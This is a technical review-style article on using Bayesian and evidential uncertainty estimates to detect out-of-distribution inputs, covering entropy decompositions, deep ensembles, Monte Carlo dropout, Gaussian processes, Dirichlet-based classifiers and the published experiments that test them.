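# Bayesian and Evidential Uncertainty for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Sequential Tasks

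## Unfamiliar inputs, two kinds of uncertainty, and sequential tasks

Out-of-distribution detection means noticing that a trained model has received an input unlike its training data. Neural networks do not do this by default. For example, a model trained only to translate English into German cannot refuse a French sentence. It splits the text into fragments, computes a probability for each possible next fragment of output, and produces a result as usual. When Malinin and Gales (2020) gave French sentences to such models in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, the models tended to copy the French into the output with high confidence.

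One remedy is to estimate the model's uncertainty and treat a high value as a warning. Bayesian methods get that value from the disagreement among many plausible models. Evidential methods get it from a single network that outputs a distribution over possible predictions. Researchers have tested both mainly on single labels, such as the name of the object in a photograph. A translated sentence or a simulated robot's walk is a chain of estimates, each depending on earlier ones, and a score that works on single labels may or may not work on such a chain.

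### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. The distribution can differ in two ways. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) give the example of a vehicle's vision system that has learned to recognise cars by day. When it sees cars at night, the images look different but the correct labels stay the same, which is called covariate shift. Semantic shift occurs when a new class appears, such as a bicycle when the system has no bicycle category.

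Engineers usually want opposite behaviour in the two cases. A good recogniser should still work in the dark, but it cannot label the bicycle correctly because none of its available answers is right. Most OOD research therefore aims to detect new classes and leaves changes of appearance to the separate study of robustness, as Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) explain in their survey, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The survey makes an exception for systems that nobody expects to transfer to new conditions, such as game-playing agents, and for high-risk uses such as medical imaging. In those cases, "distribution" refers to the inputs themselves, and any departure from training conditions is a reason to stop.

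Many sequential tasks resemble that exception more than the photograph with a missing label. An English-to-German translator has the same possible outputs when it is given a French sentence, so the sentence adds no new class. A simulator that predicts joint angles has no classes.

Detecting OOD inputs is also different from detecting wrong answers. The vision system may name a car correctly at midnight and get one wrong at noon. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that a monitor that rejects every unfamiliar input discards correct answers, while one that accepts every familiar input lets errors through. When an input belongs to a new class, the system's answer is always wrong, but the system can still make mistakes on familiar inputs.

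In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) treat detecting errors and detecting out-of-distribution inputs as separate problems and test them separately. The best score for one need not be the best for the other. In Malinin and Gales's translation experiments, the measures that best detected poor translations were not the ones that best detected out-of-distribution inputs.

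### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Some papers call them data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a weather forecaster. If she is confident that the chance of rain is 50%, her uncertainty about whether it will rain is aleatoric. If she estimates 20% from very little data, she also has epistemic uncertainty about the estimate itself.

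Most of the methods are based on the hope that epistemic uncertainty will be high on OOD inputs, because the model was not trained on similar inputs.

The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and its input features. For example, a walking robot may slip now and then on wet ground. The slips are noise to a simulator with no information about the ground, but with a moisture reading it can learn to predict some of them.

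For classification, the usual way to put numbers on the split uses entropy, which measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. In bits, the entropy of a prediction *p* is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and 1 for an even choice between two. With several models trained on the same task, one can average their predictions and compute

total uncertainty = average entropy of the individual models + mutual information.

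Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The average entropy of the individual models stands for the aleatoric part. Mutual information is what remains after subtracting it from the total, and it measures how much the models disagree. Two models and two classes are enough to see it work:

| Model A | Model B | Average | Total (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
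|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 80/20 | 20/80 | 50/50 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 99/1 | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

When both models predict 50/50, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric because the models agree. When one predicts 99/1 and the other 1/99, the total is still 1 bit, but about 0.92 bits come from their disagreement. The total alone therefore cannot distinguish an ambiguous input from one on which the models disagree.

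The other two rows show where mutual information is weak. Models at 80/20 and 20/80 favour opposite classes, yet mutual information is only 0.28 bits because each model is itself uncertain. Gillis and Trappenberg report the known criticism that mutual information can stay low when the models' predictions are spread out but distinct. When both models give 99/1, every measure in the table is close to zero. That is fine if the input is ordinary, but if it is OOD and both models have extrapolated in the same direction, none of these measures reveals the problem.

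Mutual information also has an upper limit, the logarithm of the number of models, which is 1 bit for two models and about 2.3 bits for five. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, use a related bound to argue that inputs with very different degrees of novelty can get similar scores.

For regression, where the output is a number, uncertainty is measured with variances instead of entropies. Each model outputs a mean and a variance. The average of the variances is the aleatoric part, the variance of the means is the epistemic part, and their sum is the total. If two models predict means of 1 and 3, each with a variance of 0.25, the aleatoric part is 0.25, the epistemic part is 1, and the total is 1.25.

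Researchers disagree about how far to trust the labels on these quantities. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define the reducible part of uncertainty as the drop in entropy that would follow from unlimited new data. They show that mutual information is only an estimate of that drop, and can be a bad one.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) raises a more basic objection, that uncertainty-based detectors conflate being unsure with being OOD. Aldomà and colleagues similarly argue that these scores measure uncertainty about the label given the input and don't directly measure how plausible the input itself was. The objection seems right by definition, but only experiments can show how often uncertainty and being OOD coincide in practice.

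### From a score to an alarm

Detecting OOD inputs with an uncertainty score requires a threshold, above which every input is treated as OOD. Suppose three in-distribution inputs have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and two OOD inputs have scores of 0.5 and 0.7. A threshold of 0.4 catches both OOD inputs but raises one false alarm, while a threshold of 0.65 raises no false alarms but misses one OOD input. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

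To compare scores without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged. Hendrycks and Gimpel interpret the AUROC as the chance that a randomly chosen positive example (here, an OOD input) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The small example has six such pairs, and the OOD input scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means the model tends to be less uncertain about unfamiliar inputs than about familiar ones.

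A detector with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose one input in a thousand is OOD, and a threshold catches 90% of OOD inputs but wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, the detector flags nine of the ten OOD inputs but also raises about 500 false alarms.

### Ranking and scale

Multiplying all five scores in the example by ten does not change their order, so the AUROC is still 0.83. However, the threshold of 0.4 now flags every input.

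Uncertainty estimates have good ranking if higher uncertainty goes with larger error or greater novelty, and good scale if the size of the uncertainty matches the size of the error. OOD detection as measured by AUROC requires only good ranking. A fixed alarm threshold also requires the scores to mean the same thing in use as they did when the threshold was chosen. Error bars require good scale because they indicate how large the error is likely to be.

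The usual check on an error bar is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside a stated interval. If errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve and the model reports its standard deviation correctly, the true value should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction 68% of the time and within two 95% of the time. Lower coverage means the model is overconfident. But a model can reach 68% coverage by giving every input the same, suitably wide error bar, so good coverage doesn't show that the error bars distinguish reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

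In real systems, a confidence score can rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones even when its values are wrong as probabilities. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%, which makes no sense as a probability because noise contains no digit. But its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so using confidence to detect noise gave an AUROC of 0.90.

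One learned simulator for a four-legged robot uses the disagreement among five predictors as its measure of uncertainty. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) compared that disagreement with the simulator's actual errors a hundred steps ahead and found a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect agreement in order. But in the version of the model that its developers released, the one-standard-deviation interval contained the truth only 4.6% of the time. The disagreement is therefore useful for sorting predictions from most to least doubtful, but badly misleading as an error bar.

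### Sequential tasks

In a sequential task, the output is a chain of estimates, each depending on earlier ones. Most models for such tasks are autoregressive, meaning they produce one element at a time and take their earlier outputs as part of the next input. In a translator, the probability of a sentence is the probability of its first word, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on.

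The model is normally trained with teacher forcing, which means it learns to predict each element from the true earlier values in the training data. A translation model, for example, learns to predict the fifth word of a reference translation from the four correct words before it. In use there is no reference, so it must continue from the four words it produced, even if some are wrong. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) traces teacher forcing to Williams and Zipser in 1989 and describes the resulting mismatch, known as exposure bias. Because training never includes the model's own errors, the earlier values it relies on in use differ from those in its training data.

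A chain can therefore start from a familiar input and become unfamiliar along the way. The size of this effect seems to depend on the task. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) cites evidence that it may be slight in text, but reports a considerable drop in audio quality when the model had to continue from its own output.

A rollout is a run in which a model repeatedly takes its own predictions as input, and the horizon is the number of steps. In text, a model performs a rollout when it writes a sentence, and the horizon is the sentence's length. In simulation, a model predicts a robot's next state from its current one, then uses that prediction to predict the state after it. The robot data in Singh's study have 50 readings per second, so a horizon of 100 steps covers two seconds of predicted walking.

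In control tasks, an agent follows a policy, a rule for picking actions based on the current state. Each action leads to a new state. The agent gets a real observation at each step, so it need not rely on its own forecast, but its earlier actions affect what it observes. A wrong turn, for example, can take a vehicle onto a road that was absent from its training data. Both kinds of uncertainty can apply to these decisions too. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent estimates both for the reward it expects from an action in a given state.

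A step-level uncertainty score describes a single word, state or action, while a sequence-level score describes the whole sentence, trajectory or episode. A translation model's prediction may be very uncertain for one surname in an otherwise easy sentence, but a sequence-level score that averages over the words will barely change.

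## Bayesian methods: disagreement among plausible models

Ordinary training produces one setting of a network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. Many other settings would fit the training data about as well but may produce different predictions on a new input. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions from all these settings, weighting each by how plausible the setting is given the data, and uses their disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

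### The integral and why nobody can compute it

The calculation starts from a prior *p(w)*, a distribution over weights *w* chosen before seeing any data. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, the probability that a network with those weights gives to the training labels. After rescaling so that everything adds up to one, the result is the posterior *p(w | D)*, where *D* is the training data. The prediction for a new input *x* is then

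p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw.

*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi et al., 2021) points out that ordinary training already computes how plausible one setting of the weights is relative to another. The usual loss, with a penalty on large weights, is the negative logarithm of the likelihood times a Gaussian prior, so e to the power of minus the loss gives a setting's relative plausibility. Rescaling these values into a probability distribution is hard because it requires adding them up over every possible setting. With only 100 weights and ten values for each, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ settings, and real networks have millions or billions of weights. Because weights are continuous, the exact sum is an integral, and it has no closed form because a network's output is a complicated function of its weights.

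In practice, researchers average the predictions from a manageable number of parameter settings that resemble draws from the posterior. The main methods differ in how they obtain those settings.

### Four approximations

Dropout reduces overfitting by setting randomly chosen units of a network to zero for each training example. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on. Their method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same input through the network *T* times with different units set to zero each time, then averages the outputs and uses their spread as the uncertainty. It requires no change to training, and the *T* passes can run in parallel. Gal and Ghahramani also prove that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a model built from the Gaussian processes described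 below.

In one test, Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and had them extrapolate. Far from the data, the networks' predictions were implausible with or without Monte Carlo dropout, but Monte Carlo dropout also assigned them high uncertainty.

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) identifies a weakness in the Bayesian interpretation of dropout. A posterior must depend on the training data, but engineers often set the dropout rate without using the data.

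Their own method, the deep ensemble, trains several networks from different random starting weights, five by default. Each network trains on the whole training set in its own random order. For classification, the ensemble averages the predicted probabilities. For regression, each network outputs a mean and a variance, which combine as in the earlier two-model example. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried training each network on a random resample of the data to make the networks differ more, but this made results worse. They note that such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. They offered the ensemble as an alternative to Bayesian methods, but other researchers treat its members as approximate draws from the posterior.

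The Laplace approximation starts from a single trained network and measures how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The more slowly the loss rises as a weight changes, the wider the range of plausible values for that weight. The method therefore approximates the posterior by a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with the inverse of the Hessian as its covariance. For a single weight, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1. To make predictions, one can sample weights from this Gaussian or treat the network as locally linear and calculate the output variance directly.

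The Laplace approximation needs no retraining, so it works even on a downloaded network. But the full Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries. By default, the software that Daxberger and colleagues released therefore treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain. Another option splits each layer's part of the Hessian into two smaller factors. According to *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning* (2021), this requires one pass through the training data plus a decomposition of each factor. Either way, the Gaussian describes only the neighbourhood of one solution, while the members of an ensemble may reach different ones.

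A Gaussian process does without weights and puts the prior on functions directly. Its kernel *k(x, x′)* specifies how strongly the outputs at two inputs should vary together. The variance at a new input *x* is

k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x),

where *X* stands for the training inputs, *K* holds the kernel values among them, σ² is the noise variance and *I* is the identity matrix. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is the reduction due to the data. With the popular RBF kernel, *k* depends only on the distance between two inputs and shrinks quickly as it grows. Take one noise-free training point, a prior variance of 1 and a length scale of 1. The variance is then 1 − exp(−distance²), which is 0 at the point itself, 0.63 at distance 1 and 0.98 at distance 2. Beyond that it levels off at the prior value.

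That is how an OOD detector should behave. In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) loosely describe this variance as a constant minus the density of the training data. The drawback is that the computation needed for the matrix inverse grows with the cube of the number of training examples. In their experiments on handwritten digits, D'Angelo and Henning cut each training set to 1,000 images.

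| Method | Cost in training | Cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Nothing extra if the network already uses dropout | *T* passes through one network |
| Deep ensemble | One full training run per member | One pass per member, with all members in memory |
| Laplace approximation | Curvature calculation after normal training | One pass plus a variance calculation, or one pass per sample |
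| Gaussian process | Inverse of a matrix with one row per training example | Comparison with every training example |

### The argument for using disagreement

The case for detecting OOD inputs this way has four steps:

1. Where there are training data, plausible models must fit them, so the models agree.
2. Where there are no data, nothing ties the models to a particular answer.
3. Models that are free to differ will differ.
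4. Disagreement therefore marks inputs unlike the training data.

A Gaussian process with an RBF kernel fits this description well. Neural networks can depart from it at every step.

### Models can agree and still be wrong

Fitting models to the same data makes them agree, but they may agree on a wrong answer. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, trained a deep ensemble on artificial data with one input. On the left of the input range, the true curve was hard to learn and the data had almost no noise, while on the right the curve was simple but the data were noisy. Regularisation (the part of training that favours simpler functions) kept the ensemble from learning the curve on the left. Because its members made much the same error there, the epistemic estimate stayed low. The error instead inflated the variances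 that the networks output, so it looked like noise in the data.

They also argue that a deep ensemble measures only part of the variation it should. Its members all train on one dataset, so their spread reflects random initialization and data order but not how the answer would change with a different sample of data. They drew 20 datasets, trained ten networks on each, and compared the spread with that of an ordinary ten-member ensemble, whose estimate was too low.

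One response is to vary the data as well. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a measure that gives the training examples different random weights for each network. But Jiménez and colleagues found that ensembles trained on resampled data still underestimated the full variation. They advise treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds and checking separately for shared errors, for instance on held-out data.

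How much this matters depends on the task. Estimates that are too low by the same factor everywhere still rank the inputs correctly. A shared error is more harmful because it makes the estimates too low for some inputs and not others. In this experiment, however, the hidden error was on familiar inputs, so the experiment is stronger evidence against using disagreement to find mistakes than against using it to find OOD inputs.

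### The prior decides what happens away from the data

D'Angelo and Henning challenge the idea that models' predictions are unconstrained where there are no data. In their simplest counterexample, only two functions are possible, and they differ at every input. Once the data rule one out, only the other remains, so there is no disagreement at any input, even far from the data.

Neural networks can represent many functions, but the prior still links their behaviour far from the data to their behaviour near it. An infinitely wide network with a suitable prior on its weights is equivalent to a Gaussian process, and its architecture determines the kernel. For regression, we can then compute the posterior exactly, so any failure must come from the model and its prior rather than from an approximation.

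D'Angelo and Henning did this for data in two clusters. With ReLU units, a common type that passes positive values and sets negative ones to zero, the exact uncertainty did not follow the clusters well. They attribute this to the ReLU kernel, whose prior variance differs from place to place and whose values don't correspond to distances between inputs. Networks with cosine units have a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and their uncertainty did follow the data. Finite networks behaved much like the infinite ones when they sampled the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but computationally demanding method.

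The prior on the weights also affects the uncertainty. In another of their experiments, the same network fitted the training data well under two different prior scales but gave very different uncertainties away from that data.

Choosing a better prior is difficult. Some methods let the user specify how functions should behave over a chosen region of inputs, but this requires knowing in advance where the unfamiliar inputs will be. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (2026) instead places the prior on the unknown distribution of the data. The paper argues that this preserves uncertainty in the gaps between clusters, where common approximations often underestimate it. However, the user must still choose the base distribution that governs uncertainty in those gaps.

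A prior that improves prediction can make detection worse. D'Angelo and Henning fitted data with a repeating pattern, once with an RBF kernel and once with a kernel that assumes repetition. The second kernel reduced the mean squared test error from 0.029 to 0.014, but its uncertainty no longer reflected where the training data were. That is reasonable if we know the pattern continues, but it makes the uncertainty useless for detecting new inputs.

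An ordinary ReLU classifier becomes almost completely confident as an input moves farther from the data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that in two-class problems, a Gaussian over the last layer's weights is enough to keep confidence below a limit. Far from the data, the network's output and its standard deviation grow in proportion, so their ratio, which determines the confidence there, approaches a constant.

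The limit on confidence can still be high. For a single last-layer weight with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the formula gives a maximum confidence of 96%, while a standard deviation of 4 lowers it to 69%. With a Laplace approximation, the standard deviation depends partly on the variance of the prior. A larger prior variance lowers confidence both far from the data and on familiar inputs.

### Disagreement can come from the training procedure

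Even when models are free to differ, how much they differ may have little to do with what the data leave unknown. For example, if a linear model has two weights and the training inputs use only the first, training never changes the second. For a new input that uses only the second weight, each model's prediction depends on that weight's random starting value, so the ensemble's disagreement reflects only the spread of the starting values.

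*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves a general version of this for linear models with more weights than training examples. Doubling the scale of the starting weights quadruples the ensemble's variance. In an experiment with 60 weights, 20 examples and 256 models, the measured variance differed from the formula by a median of 1.9%.

In this linear case, the exact Bayesian variance under a Gaussian prior has the same formula as the ensemble's variance, with the prior's scale in place of the arbitrary starting scale. The ensemble's scores therefore equal the Bayesian variance multiplied by a constant, so they rank inputs correctly. That constant can be greater than one, so the ensemble's estimate isn't always a lower bound on the Bayesian variance.

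Free models can also agree. In Young's second example, a hidden coin flip sets the chance of a certain label to either 10% or 90%, and the data given to the model contain no information about the result. The models learn from many simulated datasets, half with each result, so the best prediction they can learn is 50%. The true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms). For ensembles of eight small networks, mutual information fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end, because every network had learned the same 50% prediction. A detector based on total uncertainty would still have raised an alarm. Young considers an ordinary ensemble trained on one dataset closer to the linear case than to this one.

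Defenders of Bayesian methods can reply that such failures come from poor approximations, and Young's analysis partly supports this. In the coin example, some true posterior samples would give 10% and others 90%, and their mutual information would be correct. Earlier work that Young cites found that ensembles can become posterior samples if their starting weights are drawn from the prior and training stays anchored to those weights.

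This reply doesn't apply to D'Angelo and Henning's result, because their calculation for infinitely wide networks was exact. A defender of Bayesian methods would also have to argue that the prior was wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) states that mutual information meaningfully measures epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and likelihood are well specified. Engineers can seldom verify this for a large network.

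The other defence is that the scores can be useful even if the theory behind them is incomplete. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that their ensembles were more uncertain on OOD inputs and matched or beat Monte Carlo dropout.

### The ceiling on disagreement

Mutual information has the upper limit given earlier, the logarithm of the number of models. To see why, suppose *M* models have equal weight, *p*ₘ(*y*) is the probability that model *m* gives to label *y*, and *p̄*(*y*) is the average over the models. Mutual information can be written as

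average over models of Σ p_m(y) log [p_m(y) / p̄(y)],

where the sum runs over the labels. Each model contributes a share of 1/*M* to the average, so *p̄*(*y*) is at least *p*ₘ(*y*)/*M*. The ratio inside the logarithm is therefore at most *M*, and mutual information is at most log *M*. For five models that is 1.61 nats, or 2.3 bits.

Disagreement among five models reaches its upper limit only if each model is certain of a different label. With fewer labels than models, the limit is the logarithm of the number of labels, or 0.69 nats for two. The derivation does not depend on what *y* is, so it applies to an entire sentence as well as a single label.

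Aldomà and colleagues use a similar inequality to bound total uncertainty. For any label, the averaged probability is no higher than the highest probability that any member gives it, and no lower than that value divided by *M*. It follows that

L ≤ total uncertainty ≤ L + log M,

where *L* is the average of −log maxₘ *p*ₘ(*y*), with labels weighted by the averaged prediction. Adding models widens the range only logarithmically.

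A score with an upper limit can still detect OOD inputs well, because it can rank every OOD input above every familiar one. The limit becomes a problem when many inputs score close to it, or when the score is supposed to indicate how unfamiliar an input is.

### Should a detector model the inputs too?

Aldomà and colleagues trained ensembles of five small networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. They tested the ensembles on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 images and 20% images from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high total uncertainty, but so did many CIFAR-10 images. Epistemic uncertainty was not consistently higher for the house numbers.

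Epistemic uncertainty rose along with aleatoric uncertainty, although the two are supposed to measure different things. When up to half of the cat and dog labels in the training set were swapped, average aleatoric uncertainty went up and average epistemic uncertainty stayed roughly constant, as the theory predicts. But the two were still closely linked across individual images.

A further test measured accuracy on the images that remained after the most uncertain ones were removed. Epistemic uncertainty was the least useful score for choosing which images to remove, behind aleatoric uncertainty and the network's plain confidence.

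The networks in this experiment were weak, with about 68% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A model that gets about a third of familiar images wrong will probably be unsure about many of them, so its uncertainty on familiar and OOD images is more likely to overlap. The experiment shows that disagreement can fail as a detector, but better classifiers might separate familiar images from OOD ones more clearly.

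Aldomà and colleagues propose estimating the input distribution *p(x | D)* as well, and multiplying it by the usual prediction:

p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) p(y | x, D).

The first factor, called domain uncertainty, measures how plausible the input is. A house number could then get a low score even if all five networks confidently classified it as a truck. Adding the true input density to the accuracy test improved the results substantially. That density isn't available in real use, so the test shows only the potential benefit of a perfect estimate.

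In practice, likelihood estimates have performed poorly on images. Aldomà and colleagues cite work in which generative models, which learn the distribution of the inputs, gave OOD images a higher likelihood than familiar ones. They also cite work that links likelihood to how visually simple an image is. They concede that one can't tell from a low joint probability whether the input was strange or the label was uncertain.

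The Gaussian process with an RBF kernel already does something similar, since its variance is lower where training data are dense. D'Angelo and Henning warn that the link between variance and density probably gets much weaker for high-dimensional inputs such as images.

### Small training sets

Bayesian averaging should help most when data are scarce and many different models remain plausible. Raina and Schmah (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. They used variational inference, another way to approximate the posterior, to learn a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, then drew 500 networks from the resulting distribution.

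One group of experiments used 500, 1,000 or 5,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The OOD images were clothing, letters in various fonts, Japanese characters and characters from 50 alphabets. The other group used 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and started from weights trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. Its OOD images were house numbers, scenes, textures and photographs from CIFAR-100. The table gives the average AUROC over the four OOD datasets in each group. The ordinary network's score is the entropy of its single prediction.

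| Training data | Ordinary network, entropy | Bayesian, total uncertainty | Bayesian, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 500 images | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| MNIST, 1,000 images | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| MNIST, 5,000 images | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 5,000 images | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The Bayesian advantage was largest with 500 digits, where the ordinary network on average did slightly worse than guessing. On the characters from 50 alphabets, its AUROC was 0.15, so it was usually more certain about those characters than about digits.

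Part of that advantage may come from the Bayesian network being a better classifier. With 500 digits, it was 93% accurate and the ordinary network 84%. But with 5,000 digits, their accuracies were within one percentage point and the Bayesian scores were still far better, so accuracy can't fully explain the advantage.

On CIFAR-10, total uncertainty barely beat the ordinary network, and mutual information did much worse than both. Raina and Schmah blame the simple Gaussian prior they used there, since the digit experiments used a more flexible mixture of two Gaussians. This is plausible, but the images, the architecture and the use of pretrained weights also changed, so the effect of the prior can't be separated from theirs. In a related finding, *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) reports that the choice of posterior approximation affected results at least as much as the choice of uncertainty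 score.

In both sets of experiments, the scores with the highest average AUROC were based not on disagreement but on logits, the raw outputs that a network converts into probabilities, averaged over the 500 sampled networks. The best of these scores averaged 0.94 with 1,000 digits and 0.93 on CIFAR-10, so averaging over many models helped even where measuring their disagreement did not.

The Bayesian scores took 0.03 to 0.12 seconds to compute, compared with 0.002 to 0.03 seconds for the ordinary ones. Raina and Schmah did not include a deep ensemble, so it is unclear whether five ordinary networks would have done as well as 500 sampled ones.

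## Evidential classification: one network that outputs a distribution over predictions

Evidential classification trains one network to output a second-order distribution, which is a distribution over possible predictions. The width of this distribution measures epistemic uncertainty. Because the method needs only one pass through one network, where an ensemble needs several, it runs about as fast as an ordinary classifier. Critics accept that it can detect OOD inputs, but they have proved that under the usual training losses the width does not reflect how much data supports a prediction.

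### The Dirichlet distribution

With *K* classes, a prediction is a list of *K* probabilities that add up to one. A Dirichlet distribution gives a density to every such list. It has one positive parameter per class, α₁ to α_K, and the density at the probabilities p₁ to p_K is proportional to

p₁^(α₁ − 1) × p₂^(α₂ − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1).

Let *S*, the concentration, be the sum of the parameters. The probability of class *k* has mean α_k / S and variance (α_k / S)(1 − α_k / S) / (S + 1). The ratios between the parameters therefore determine the prediction, and *S* determines how narrow the distribution around it is.

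For three classes, the parameters (1, 1, 1) and (100, 100, 100) both predict a probability of one third for each class. With (1, 1, 1), the density is uniform, so all lists of class probabilities are equally plausible, and the standard deviation of each probability is 0.24. With (100, 100, 100), the standard deviation is only 0.03, so the output represents near certainty that the three classes are equally likely.

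Mutual information works here as it does for ensembles, except that the average runs over the whole Dirichlet distribution and not over a few models:

| Parameters | Prediction (%) | *S* | *K*/*S* | Total uncertainty (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 33/33/33 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0.38 |
| (100, 100, 100) | 33/33/33 | 300 | 0.01 | 1.58 | 0.005 |
| (9, 1, 1) | 82/9/9 | 11 | 0.27 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

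The word "evidence" comes from treating the parameters as counts. Suppose someone repeatedly draws a marble from a bag that holds three colours and puts it back. The parameters start at (1, 1, 1) because they know nothing about the mixture. Bayes' rule adds 1 to a colour's parameter each time that colour is drawn, so after eight draws, all red, the parameters are (9, 1, 1).

A classifier has nothing to count in this way, because a new photograph has usually never appeared before. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, have the network output the counts. For each class, it produces a non-negative number *e*_k, called the evidence, and adds 1 to get α_k. Evidence of (8, 0, 0) gives the parameters (9, 1, 1), a top probability of 9/11 or 0.82, and an uncertainty of K/S = 3/11. With no evidence, the uncertainty is 1.

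### Prior Networks

A few months earlier, Malinin and Gales (2018) had described the Prior Network, a classifier that outputs Dirichlet parameters, in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*. They wanted the Dirichlet distribution to concentrate near one class for a clear input, to concentrate around an even split for a familiar but ambiguous input, and to be flat for an OOD input. They call the distribution's width "distributional uncertainty" and separate it from uncertainty about the network's weights, though other researchers often count it as epistemic uncertainty.

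Ordinary training can't produce these shapes. If the parameters are the exponentials of the network's raw outputs, the average prediction is the same as a standard classifier's output. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability this prediction gives to the correct class. Multiplying every parameter by ten leaves the prediction unchanged, so (9, 1, 1) and (90, 10, 10) have the same loss, and training doesn't favour either concentration.

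Malinin and Gales train the network on two sets of inputs, one familiar and one OOD. The target for a familiar input is a sharp Dirichlet on the correct class, with a concentration that the engineer chooses in advance. The target for an OOD input, which can be artificial noise or an image from another dataset, is the flat Dirichlet with all parameters equal to 1. The loss is the sum of the average distance between output and target on each set. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

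This loss handles ambiguous inputs poorly. Suppose a certain kind of blurry image shows a cat 60% of the time and a dog 40% of the time. The targets are then sharp peaks at "cat" and at "dog", and a single Dirichlet can cover both only by spreading out, which can lower accuracy. In 2019 Malinin and Gales swapped the two distributions inside the KL divergence. The combined target then becomes a single sharp Dirichlet with its evidence split 60 to 40, as Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*

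The larger difficulty is that the network needs OOD examples for training, and it may learn to give flat outputs for those examples without doing so for other unfamiliar inputs. When Shen and colleagues trained the 2019 version on CIFAR-10 photographs, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD examples, it detected other OOD images less well than a method that used a closely related loss and no OOD examples. Its results also depended on the architecture, and detection improved when they removed batch normalisation, a layer that rescales values inside the network.

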